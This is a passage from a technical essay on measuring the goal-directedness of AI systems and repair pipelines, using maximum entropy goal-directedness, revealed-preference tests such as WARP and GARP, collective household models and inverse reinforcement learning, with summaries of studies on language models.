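MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) use random choice as the baseline in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much prediction improves over that baseline when one supposes that a system optimizes a given utility function with some level of competence. Inverse reinforcement learning is instead used to infer which utility function a system optimizes.

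Their example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with equal probability. The mouse moves left or right and either gets the cheese or doesn't. The proposed utility function gives +1 for cheese and −1 for no cheese. An observer who knew only this function and the mouse's average success would have no grounds for assuming anything else about how it moves. So for each average utility that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, which is the meaning of "maximum entropy". For a single decision, this policy has the form

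π(d | s) ∝ exp(β × E[U | d, s])

where s is what the system observes, d is an action, and β measures competence. At β = 0 the policy is random, and as β grows it settles on the best action. The observer picks the β that best predicts the real behavior and subtracts the score of random choice:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π(d | s) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and the average runs over what the system really does. When there are several decisions, the terms add up.

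If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, and the model policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. Its score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random choice scores −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, MEG is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69 nats, the maximum for a two-way choice.

For the repair pipeline, 90% agreement with an objective in a two-way choice gives a score of 0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.69, or about 0.37 nats. W and T both get this score, with a best β of about 2.2. Under C, the expected utilities of the two changes are closer together, but a β of about 2.4 compensates and yields the same 90% policy, so C also scores 0.37. MEG can show that the submissions are far from random, but its scores don't favor any of these objectives over the others.

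Adjusting β keeps the score from depending on the scale of the utilities. Doubling every utility does not change the preferences they represent, so it should not change the score. If β were fixed at 1, the perfect mouse would score −0.13 with the original utility function and −0.018 with the doubled one, which would wrongly suggest that it wanted the cheese more in the second case.

MEG also gives the constant utility function a score of zero, because if nothing a system does can affect its expected utility, every policy achieves the same average, and the most random of them picks actions purely by chance. MacDermott and colleagues point out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some objective defined over its own actions. To rule out such a tailor-made function, an observer has to define the objective over something else, such as the state of the world afterwards. For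 this reason, the researchers see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it outputs. A pipeline that writes reports would raise the same problem unless the observer could measure the reports' effects.

One of their theorems is relevant to the choice between T and C. If a decision affects a later variable only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for objectives about the intermediate variable as for objectives about the later one. So if the repair pipeline's critic judges changes only by their test results, and the critic counts as part of the environment, the best-scoring objective about test results scores at least as high as the best-scoring objective about approval.

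An objective can predict a system's behavior well and still be the wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues ran a program on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top edge and wind that sometimes blew the program toward it. When they widened the goal from one square to four, the optimal policy's score for the true objective fell from 37.8 to 18.9 nats, because more policies now did well and success was weaker evidence that a policy was aiming for the goal. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function with the highest score. With four goal squares, this function scored 35.4 nats, nearly twice as much as the true one. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted it better. Choosing the objective with the highest score would therefore attribute to the program a preference for the nearest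 goal squares that its designers never gave it.

Computing MEG requires trying out other policies in the same environment, so a log of past runs is not enough. The score also describes the system's behavior only in the situations it has met, and can change when those situations do.

### Tests on language models

A system can fail because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use the skill it has, and MEG gives both a low score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate them. They define goal-directedness as

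GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-capability performance − random performance)

A model that makes full use of its skills scores 1 even if those skills are poor. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10%. Towers from two random blocks average 15 cm. If a model measures well enough to build towers averaging 17 cm, but its actual towers average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random blocks and scores 0.75.

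Everitt and colleagues estimated how well a model's skill would let it perform by testing it on the parts of the task separately. They asked it to estimate the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 towers built by someone who made the same errors and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, the model had to build two towers of nearly equal height. In the harder versions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia interrupted the work.

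They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more readings, but didn't. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable property of each model.

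*GDM paper*, an online commentary on these results, objects that the test is already near its ceiling, since Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and GPT-4 scores above 70%. The objection is fair for a test meant to track progress, and models have improved a great deal since early 2025. The commentary also notes that the method works only where a task divides cleanly into parts whose results predict the whole. Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. A model that skipped measurements may have been pursuing something else that its training rewarded, such as short answers.

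In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for evidence of this sort. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, move to a goal square in text-based mazes that it could see in full. Its share of optimal moves fell from 97% on the smallest mazes to 79% on the largest, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went toward the key. They suspect that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Assuming that the model wants to reach the goal square predicts most of these runs well, and the exceptions also follow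 a pattern.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The best probe identified what was in each cell of the maze with roughly 70 to 75% accuracy. It placed the model and the goal near their true positions but recorded the walls poorly. They used these readings to reconstruct the map the model seemed to be using, then worked out which moves would have been optimal on that map. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on its decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze.

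That second figure suggests that many of the mistakes came from a wrong picture of the maze. But predictions based on the real maze were still more accurate overall, at about 87%, so the decoded beliefs improved prediction only where those predictions failed. Arghal and colleagues got higher figures when they allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal. Some of that rise is expected, because each extra candidate gives a move another chance to count as optimal. This is a mild form of the vacuity problem, caused by flexible beliefs rather than a flexible objective.

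Another probe was used to predict the model's plan from its internal activity. After the model had finished reasoning, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, against 0.1% for guessing. So the model's activity contains some information about its plan, though we don't yet know whether the model uses that information where the probes found it. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in single layers at those positions, the model's choices didn't change. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, and only at certain positions in the text.

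### Whether the numbers measure anything

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Several of their arguments use variations of the mouse example. In one, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it moves. A mouse that wanted to collect black holes would then behave no differently from one that moved at random.

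MEG gives this mouse a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that the verdict depends on how someone models the situation, and that zero is also the highest score available there, so every possible behavior is equally goal-directed. Both points are correct, but they matter little if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. The mouse's movements provide no evidence either way about black holes. If an engineer gave the repair pipeline a critic that approved everything, C would likewise score zero for the planner and executor, because their choices would not affect approval. If they still chose the right change 80% of the time, W would score 0.19.

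Granularity is a harder problem for any measure. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal always gives a new goal, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to tell the two apart. An observer can separate some of these goals by changing the environment, for instance by offering a different cheese, but others will lead to the same actions in every test anyone can run. It is therefore sensible to report all the objectives that tie, as with W, T and C, and to prefer the simpler ones only for a stated reason. This doesn't identify the one true description of the goal, but the tied objectives are still useful for prediction because they agree about the cases tested.

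Rajcic and Søgaard also put two mice in the maze. Each sees what the other does, and they move at the same time. If they compete for the cheese, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects the first to do. MEG assumes that one agent faces an environment that isn't reasoning about it. Game theory can handle this mutual dependence, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

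This objection is weaker for a planner-executor-critic pipeline than for two rival mice. The components act in turn, and the code connecting them determines what each one receives. The critic's comments on one plan affect the next, so a model with separate variables for each round has no circular dependencies. An observer can also hold the critic's policy fixed and measure the planner against it. The result holds only until someone changes the critic, and it may be of little use for hundreds of agents that adapt to one another.

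Rajcic and Søgaard use an experiment to argue against methods that look inside a model. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained a probe to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The probe did no better than chance. They conclude that a goal can take so many internal forms that there is nothing uniform for a probe to find. The experiment shows that reading goals from weights is difficult, but the failure doesn't extend to every internal method. Arghal and colleagues read activity rather than weights and recovered the goal's approximate position, although finding where a model represents the goal square doesn't establish that the model is trying to reach it.

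Rajcic and Søgaard would accept these measures as practical tools if their users stated the assumptions behind them. Two people who compute MEG with the same variables, candidate objectives and baseline will get the same number. But users still have to choose these inputs, and for a pipeline the choice greatly affects the result.

### When several components make the decision

Computing MEG requires specifying which variables are the system's decisions. For a single mouse, the choice is obvious. For the repair pipeline, the decision could be the planner's proposal, that proposal together with the critic's verdict, or the change that the loop finally releases. The table uses the original invoicing example, with a planner that is right 80% of the time and a critic that is wrong 5% of the time.

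| What counts as the decision | Score for W or T | Score for C | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's proposal | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| The proposal and the verdict in one round | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.39 |
| The change finally released | 0.62 | 0 | 0.69 |

The components behave identically in all three rows. In the first row, the critic belongs to the environment, and the objectives tie as before. In the second, the pipeline controls approval. A system whose only objective was approval would then approve everything, but the real pipeline approves very few useless repairs, so C predicts its behavior badly. In the last row, the code releases only approved changes, so approval is certain whatever the change, and C becomes another black hole.

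W therefore predicts better than C once the critic is included in the system. This doesn't show whether any component cares about working software, because the critic's habit of rejecting code that fails tests is enough to produce the difference. T matches W in every row, and the two would differ only if the tests missed a bug.

More components also make random choice an easier baseline to beat. Each additional two-way decision adds 0.69 nats to the highest possible score, so a pipeline can score higher than a single agent just because it makes more decisions. Dividing the score by this maximum helps a little. W reaches 41% of the maximum in the second row and 90% in the third.

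Everitt and colleagues' measure raises a different difficulty. They tested models without scaffolding, and their method assumes that a model understands how the parts of a task fit together. In a pipeline, code combines some of those parts. If the code truncates an error message before passing it to the planner, the pipeline will do worse than its components' separate results predict. The score would make this look like a lack of effort, but the fault is in the code, and a motivating prompt would not fix it.

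For someone who can inspect the components, the right baseline is what they already know about them, not random choice. An engineer who knows the planner's success rate and the critic's two approval rates can predict the proposal and the verdict 0.69 nats a round better than chance. Predicting from W, the attributed objective, is only 0.57 nats better than chance, so it is about 0.12 nats a round worse than using the rates. W could still help with a new kind of bug, for which the engineer has no rates yet but can tell which change would make the software work.

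## Testing whether a pipeline's choices fit one ranking

Predictive gain scores one candidate objective at a time. If W, T and C all scored badly, an objective nobody had thought of might still do well. Revealed preference, a method from economics, can rule out many objectives at once. The observer offers the same chooser different sets of options, called menus, and checks whether any single ranking would have produced all of its choices. If one would, the choices are rationalizable.

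### The weak axiom

Paul Samuelson introduced the basic condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP), in 1938. Under WARP, if a chooser takes one option when a second is available, it never takes the second when the first is available.

Suppose an engineer gives the repair pipeline the same bug several times, starting from the same state, and permits different repairs each time. The pipeline rolls back the last update when the only alternative is to rewrite the faulty function, and it does the same when it may also restart the server. These choices satisfy WARP. They would violate it if the pipeline had rewritten the function once restarting was permitted, because rolling back was still possible and the pipeline had earlier chosen it over rewriting.

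Manzini and Mariotti (2007), in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice*, note that if the observer has seen a choice from every possible menu, WARP holds exactly when one ranking from best to worst explains all the choices. The ranking can't contain ties, so the constant utility function is excluded. It also has to work for every menu, which rules out the tailor-made utility function.

Passing the test is stronger evidence when there are more options. Three options form four menus of at least two options each, which allow 24 possible patterns of choices. Only six of those patterns satisfy WARP, one for each ranking, so a pipeline that picked at random would pass a quarter of the time. With four options there are 20,736 patterns and 24 rankings, so a random chooser would pass about once in 864 attempts. A pipeline may also choose differently when it gets the same menu twice, so the observer has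 to present each menu repeatedly and record how often the pipeline picks each option.

### Spending a budget

Testers often can't offer a pipeline every menu, but the prices it faces vary from task to task. Suppose a pipeline has $8 to spend on each task and divides it between test runs and code reviews. A test run costs $2 and a review $1 in the first task, and the prices are reversed in the second. The table shows how two pipelines might spend the money.

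| Pipeline | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 test run, 6 reviews | 6 test runs, 1 review |
| B | 4 test runs, 0 reviews | 0 test runs, 4 reviews |

Pipeline A's choices are consistent. It could not have afforded its second purchase in the first task, where it would have cost $13, so we can't infer from the first choice which purchase it ranks higher. The same holds in reverse. Pipeline B bought four test runs in the first task, when it could have bought four reviews for $4 and had $4 left over. In the second task it bought the four reviews, when it could likewise have bought four test runs for $4 and had $4 left over. If more tests and more reviews are always better, no ranking can explain both choices.

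With three or more tasks, choices can contradict each other in a cycle, where the first purchase ranks above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles. If a series of choices ranks purchase 1 at least as high as purchase n, then purchase 1 must not have been cheaper than purchase n when the chooser made purchase n.

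Afriat's theorem, from 1967, connects GARP to utility functions. As Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, presents it, the data satisfy GARP exactly when some utility function that always increases with more of any good explains them. This holds exactly when there are numbers φ and λ, with every λ positive, such that for every pair of tasks s and k

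φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ · (βₛ − βₖ)

Here αₖ lists the prices in task k, βₖ lists the amounts bought, φₖ is the utility of that purchase, and λₖ is roughly what an extra dollar would have been worth in that task. For pipeline B the inequalities are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ − 4λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ − 4λ₂, so each purchase would need a lower utility than the other, which is impossible. For pipeline A they are φ₂ ≤ φ₁ + 5λ₁ and φ₁ ≤ φ₂ + 5λ₂, which hold when φ₁ = φ₂ = 0 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1.

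The theorem also turns these numbers into a utility function. For pipeline A, with t test runs and r reviews, it is

U(t, r) = min(2t + r − 8, t + 2r − 8)

If both prices were $1, a pipeline maximizing this function would buy four test runs and four reviews. But setting φ₂ to 2 also satisfies the inequalities, and the prediction is then five test runs and three reviews. The only choice GARP rules out at these prices is spending the whole budget on one of the two. Krishnamurthy therefore recommends estimating the whole set of utility functions that fit, because a single best guess would look more precise than the data justify.

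The computation is easy even for large logs. A linear program, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions, can check N tasks with 2N unknowns and about N² conditions. The theorem also shows that if any increasing utility function fits a finite set of purchases, so does one with diminishing returns and no jumps. An observer could therefore never learn from such data that a pipeline's real objective had a sudden threshold, such as no value at all for fewer than three reviews.

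### A planner that shortlists and a critic that picks

A pipeline can violate WARP even if every component is consistent. Suppose the repair pipeline can fix a bug in three ways:

- **x**: a fast patch without tests
- **y**: a workaround that leaves the faulty code in place
- **z**: the same patch as x, with tests

The planner drops x whenever z is available, because z is the same patch done more carefully. It doesn't rank either patch against the workaround, y, so otherwise it passes everything on to the critic. The critic favors changes that are quick to review, so it ranks x over y over z and picks the highest-ranked option it receives.

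| Menu | Planner passes on | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|
| x, y | x, y | x |
| y, z | y, z | y |
| x, z | z | z |
| x, y, z | y, z | y |

The pipeline prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. It also violates WARP directly, because it chooses x when only x and y are available but y when z is available too. Here y is the workaround and z is the tested patch, so adding the tested patch to the options makes the pipeline ship the workaround. An engineer who wanted the tested patch would have to forbid the workaround.

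No strict ranking of the three repairs fits these choices. If all three produce correct invoices, W still fits, but only because it ranks them equally. The choices therefore don't refute "it wants the software to work", but they do show that no single fixed ranking can explain how the pipeline chooses among working repairs.

Manzini and Mariotti call this kind of procedure a rational shortlist method. One criterion removes options, a second picks from the rest, and both stay the same for every menu. They apply it to an arbitrator who first rejects any settlement if another would be better for everyone, then picks the fairest of those left. For some sets of three settlements, the arbitrator's choices form the same cycle as in the table. The cycle can occur only because the first criterion leaves some pairs of options unranked. If the planner had ranked all three repairs, it would have passed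 along only one each time, and the pipeline's choices would have followed the planner's ranking.

The shortlist account is also testable, because Manzini and Mariotti prove that choices fit it if and only if they satisfy two conditions. The first, called Expansion, is that an option chosen from each of two menus is also chosen from the two menus combined. The second is a weaker form of WARP. If x is chosen when only x and y are available, and x is also chosen from a larger menu containing y, then y is not chosen from any part of that larger menu that includes x.

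With three options, Expansion is the main condition to test. Suppose the pipeline had picked x over y and x over z, but y from all three. The planner could not have dropped x from the full menu, because it had kept x against y and against z. The critic could not have rejected x either, for the same reason. Adding more components in sequence, each with its own fixed criterion, would not explain the pattern. An observer who saw it repeatedly would have to conclude that some component's criterion changed with the menu.

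An observer who sees only the pipeline's choices can't tell which component did what. In the example, the observer can work out that something rejects z in favor of y, but that could be the critic's ranking or an extra rule in the planner. Reading the planner's shortlists would settle which it is. The choices also don't show how the critic ranks x against z, because the planner never passes both on. An engineer would have to send the critic both patches directly to find out.

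A cycle may not show that a system has no aim, since people and animals produce cycles too. Manzini and Mariotti cite an experiment in which 64% of the participants showed at least one cycle among three options. In another, gray jays chose between raisins placed at different distances along a tube. All the birds preferred one raisin at 28 cm to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred the single raisin to the three. However, *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites later work on human choice in which clear violations became rare once researchers allowed for random variation in people's answers. Random variation can't explain the shortlisting pipeline's cycle, which occurs every time. But anyone who knows the two criteria can predict all four of the pipeline's choices, so its behavior is orderly even though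 no single ranking describes it.

### More rankings, or different options

When no single ranking fits the choices, one response is to use several. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) look for the smallest number of rankings that can explain a set of choices if a different ranking may apply to each menu. Choices that need only one ranking are rational in the ordinary sense. The explanation becomes less informative as the number of rankings required grows.

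The shortlisting pipeline requires two rankings. The critic's own ranking, x over y over z, explains the choices from {x, y} and {y, z}. A ranking of y over z over x explains the choices from the other two menus, which both contain x and z. This second ranking is the critic's with x moved to the bottom, which is in effect what the planner's rule does. The pair is therefore natural to interpret, but the rankings y over x over z and z over x over y together explain the choices equally well, and neither of them is the critic's.

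Two is also the most that three options could ever require. Kalai and colleagues prove that N − 1 rankings are always enough for N options. The proof is short:

1. Take any option b that the chooser does not pick from the full menu.
2. For each other option, write a ranking with that option first and b second. This gives N − 1 rankings.
3. If the chooser picks something other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains the choice.
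4. If it picks b, then some option is missing from the menu, since b doesn't win from the full one. The ranking that puts the missing option first now has b at the top.

Two rankings can explain any pattern of choices among x, y and z, so finding that two explain the pipeline's choices is uninformative. A low count becomes informative with more options, because the share of possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls toward zero as the number of options, N, grows.

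The number of rankings needed to explain a pipeline's choices is only a rough guide to the pipeline's simplicity. A pipeline that always takes the second-largest change follows a one-sentence rule, but explaining its choices among 1,024 options would take ten rankings. A pipeline that takes the median change would need nearly as many rankings as there are options. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is crude and call for more structured versions. Manzini and Mariotti's shortlist is one, since it fixes the order of the criteria in advance.

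Another response keeps the single ranking and changes the description of the options. The economist Amartya Sen discussed a guest who always takes the second-largest slice of cake. The guest's choices look inconsistent if slices are described only by size, but they become consistent if the description includes whether a slice is the largest on the plate, which the guest avoids as greedy. A menu can also give the chooser information about the options. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner picks chicken over steak but switches to steak on learning that the restaurant serves frog's legs. The diner may infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak.

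The same treatment works on the pipeline. Releasing an untested patch when a tested version exists is arguably a different act from releasing it when none does. If we call the first act x′, the pipeline's choices fit the ranking x over y over z over x′. The pipeline prefers repairs that are quick to review, but it will not skip tests that are already written. This is a reasonable objective for a maintenance team. Only the pipeline as a whole has this objective, since the planner doesn't compare patches with workarounds and the critic doesn't consider whether a tested version exists.

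The drawback is that fewer observations could now contradict the explanation. The table shows how many of the 24 possible patterns of choice among x, y and z would fit each explanation.

| Explanation | Patterns allowed |
|---|---|
| One ranking of x, y and z | 6 |
| One ranking of x, y, z and x′ | 10 |
| A fixed shortlist, then a fixed pick | 12 |
| Two rankings, either of which may apply to any menu | 24 |
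| One ranking, with every option relabeled for each menu | 24 |

The last row is the tailor-made utility function again. If "x from a menu with y" and "x from a menu with y and z" count as different options, no option appears on two menus, so no choices can conflict.

Introducing x′ alone is much more modest, and it allows slightly fewer patterns than the shortlist account. It would also be better supported if it carried over to other tasks. It suggests, for example, that the pipeline will refuse a configuration change that lacks a rollback script when a version with one is available. If the observer has to invent a new exception for each new kind of task, the single ranking merely lists past choices. Kalai and colleagues agree with Sen that an observer who knows of a motive missing from the options should add it, even when a small number of rankings would also work. In a pipeline, the components'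 prompts are an obvious place to look for such motives.

### Households and other groups

The critic in the shortlisting pipeline had no influence over what the planner removed. Many groups instead make trade-offs between their members' aims, and economists have tested whether households do this. The older unitary model treats a household as one person with one utility function. In the collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori helped to develop, each member has their own utility function. The model assumes only that the household's decisions are Pareto-efficient, meaning that no available alternative would make one member better off without making another worse off.

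*Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (Browning and Chiappori, 1998) tested both models on Canadian household spending surveys. If a household maximizes a single utility function, a small rise in the price of coffee should change its purchases of tea as much as an equal rise in the price of tea changes its purchases of coffee, once income is adjusted for the loss of purchasing power. The tests rejected this symmetry for two-person households but not for people living alone. They also rejected income pooling, the prediction that a couple's total income affects what it buys but the split between the partners does not. The collective model allows only restricted departures from symmetry, and the tests did not reject any of its restrictions for couples.

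The comparison with people living alone makes this result persuasive, because they should have failed the test too if the survey data or the method had been at fault. The result suggests that combining two ordinary decision makers can be enough to produce choices that don't fit a single objective.

These tests can be run with only prices and the household's total purchases. *The Collective Model of Household Consumption* (Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen, 2007) derives conditions for doing so, with a structure much like GARP's. Someone who could see only a pipeline's bills might be able to use similar conditions, although a bill doesn't record everything that a component's preferences could depend on.

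Snow and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse RL for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination*, apply the same ideas to machines. Their main example is a radar operator who wants to know whether several drones are coordinating. The radar's signal acts as the prices, and the drones' maneuvers act as the purchases. The name of the method comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which more often means inferring a reward function from sequences of actions. They define a coordinated group as one that maximizes a weighted sum of its members' utilities,

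μ₁U₁(β¹) + μ₂U₂(β²) + …

subject to a limit on the group's total spending. Here βⁱ is what member i receives and μᵢ is the weight on that member's utility. The test is a linear program that looks for numbers u and λ, with every λ positive, such that for every member i and every pair of occasions s and t

uⁱₛ ≤ uⁱₜ + λⁱₜ αₜ · (βⁱₛ − βⁱₜ)

If such numbers exist, they give a utility function for each member, and the observer can predict the range of efficient responses to a new signal. If none exist, a further calculation finds the smallest relaxation of the inequalities that would let the group pass. Snow and Krishnamurthy also provide a version of the test for noisy measurements that keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting a coordinated group below a chosen limit.

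A pass shows only that the members' behavior is compatible with coordination. The inequalities for each member are Afriat's inequalities for that member, so two strangers who shop in the same store and never meet would pass together if each passed alone. Their purchases are efficient in the technical sense, because at shared prices neither could gain without spending some of the other's money. To show that the members actually coordinate, an observer would need other evidence, such as messages between them or a change in one member's behavior after an intervention on another.

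### Fixed weights and shifting weights

Whether a group like this has one objective depends on the weights. If they are fixed, the weighted sum is itself a utility function. It assigns a number to every way of dividing resources among the members, and the group picks the division with the highest number. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) therefore refers to a collective household utility function. The group's total purchases then also satisfy GARP, because each total can be given the score of the best way to divide it.

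Suppose the planner and the critic share the $8 budget from the earlier example, and each uses its own test runs and reviews. A test run is worth 3 to the planner and 1 to the critic, and a review is worth 1 to the planner and 3 to the critic. Both components' values are weighted equally. In the first task, when reviews are cheap, the best use of the money is to buy eight reviews for the critic. In the second task, it is to buy eight test runs for the planner. These choices satisfy GARP because neither purchase was affordable in the other task.

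Now suppose the joining code gives the planner three times the critic's weight in the first task and the critic three times the planner's weight in the second, perhaps because the second task involves security. In the first task, a dollar spent on test runs for the planner adds 3 × 3/2 = 4.5 to the weighted sum, and no other use of a dollar adds more than 3, so the pipeline buys four test runs. By the same arithmetic, it buys four reviews in the second task. These are pipeline B's choices, which fit no single utility function even though both decisions were efficient and neither component's preferences changed.

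Snow and Krishnamurthy's linear program does not detect this difference. They state their theorem for fixed weights, but pipeline B passes the test even though no fixed weights fit it. The inequalities require only that an extra dollar be worth at least twice as much to the planner in the second task as in the first, and at most half as much to the critic. Each requirement is easy to meet separately. With fixed weights, the group would spend its money so that an extra dollar had the same weighted value for both components in each task. The two λs would then have to rise or fall together, but the inequalities require the planner's to rise and the critic's to fall.

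The inequalities fit a looser definition of coordination, in which the weights may change from one occasion to the next. *Identifying Coordination in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2022), which presents an earlier version of the test, uses that definition and interprets the weights as bargaining power, as does Krishnamurthy's account. An observer testing whether a group has one objective should also require that the ratio between the members' λs stay constant.

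Redescribing outcomes can also make choices with shifting weights fit a single objective. If the critic's weight depends only on whether a task involves security, "four reviews on a security task" could count as a different outcome from "four reviews on an ordinary task". The single objective would be a useful summary if the rule for setting the weight were simple and stable. If the weights depend on the prices themselves, or on which component produced the longest message, the objective would have to include details that hardly anyone would call part of an aim.

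### Choices and behavior in language models

Several studies from 2026 applied these methods to single language models. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, to choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, which were either policies or numbers of lives saved in different religious groups, nationalities or animal species. They fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and topic. The choices also passed checks for cycles.

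Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether the models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations, supposedly for a competition. The researchers told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or bottom third of its ranking. Judges who could not see which outcome was promised compared an entry written for a top-third outcome with one written for a bottom-third outcome.

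| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first prompt's entry won | Clear effects, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Urged to do well or not | 76.8% | 25 |
| Called "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 |

The last column counts combinations of a model and a writing task. Promising a high-ranked outcome made no detectable difference. The other two rows show that the models could do better work and that the judges could tell. The models may not have believed in the imaginary sponsor, but they did respond to some promised outcomes. When the prize was something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no stated prize. That effect may come from training against helping with harm in general, since Zhou and Ackerman picked the harmful causes without using any model's ranking.

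A utility function can therefore predict a model's choices very well but predict how hard it will work only about as well as chance. In Dennett's terms, the ranking is a real pattern, but it holds only for a particular kind of question.

*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies choices with uncertain results. The researchers gave four model configurations medical cases and asked separately for the probability that the patient had a disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They needed the probability because the same decision can follow from different aims. A model that diagnoses a disease at a reported probability of 30% may be treating a missed case as much worse than a false alarm. If the decision was actually based on a probability of 80%, it would reveal much less about the model's priorities.

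Yamin and colleagues used these answers to estimate how heavily each model weighed a missed case against a false alarm. The models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent with the estimates. All the models had trouble describing the trade-off that best explained their decisions and adopting a different one when told to. An engineer should therefore not rely on asking a planner what its priorities are.

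Ford and colleagues found less consistency when they asked for amounts of money. They gave six models a description of a traveler's or renter's preferences and asked what the person would pay for a given flight, apartment or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one option would have to change to make the person indifferent between two. If a model's answers to the first question are $300 for one flight and $250 for another, its answer to the second should be that the cheaper flight has to cost $50 less than the other. The models' answers disagreed by large amounts, even after averaging over repeated answers. This is compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's result because a model can rank options consistently without assigning them consistent values. A ranking is enough to pick the best of several certain outcomes, but weighing a large risk against a small gain also requires values.

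These experiments tested single models, and a pipeline doesn't necessarily share its components' consistency or inconsistency. The shortlisting planner and critic are both consistent, yet together they produce a cycle. A pipeline can also be consistent when its planner has cyclic preferences. If the planner eventually proposes every available repair, and the critic approves only the one the critic ranks highest, the pipeline's releases will follow the critic's ranking.

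The results may matter differently for different components. A critic that compares two plans does something close to the task on which Zhou and Ackerman's models were most consistent. An executor produces work of better or worse quality, and the fitted preferences made no difference to the quality of the models' work. To test whether a ranking describes the whole pipeline, an engineer would have to vary the menus given to the whole pipeline, fit a ranking to what it releases, and then check that ranking against behavior other than its choices from menus, such as how many rounds it spends on a repair before giving up.

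## Inferring the objective with inverse reinforcement learning

A pipeline makes a series of choices that determine how many rounds it spends on a repair, and each choice changes the situation it faces next. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an objective from such sequences of choices. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) defined the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior in a Markov decision process.

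A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. These transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for the policy that collects the most discounted reward on average, whereas inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from the policy.

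Ng and Russell found that any given policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. These always include a reward of zero everywhere, which is the constant utility function again. They suggested choosing the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives, and a linear program can find this reward. But this approach assumes the observed behavior is optimal, and if a log contains mistakes, there may be no nontrivial reward that makes everything in it optimal.

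### A model of noisy choice

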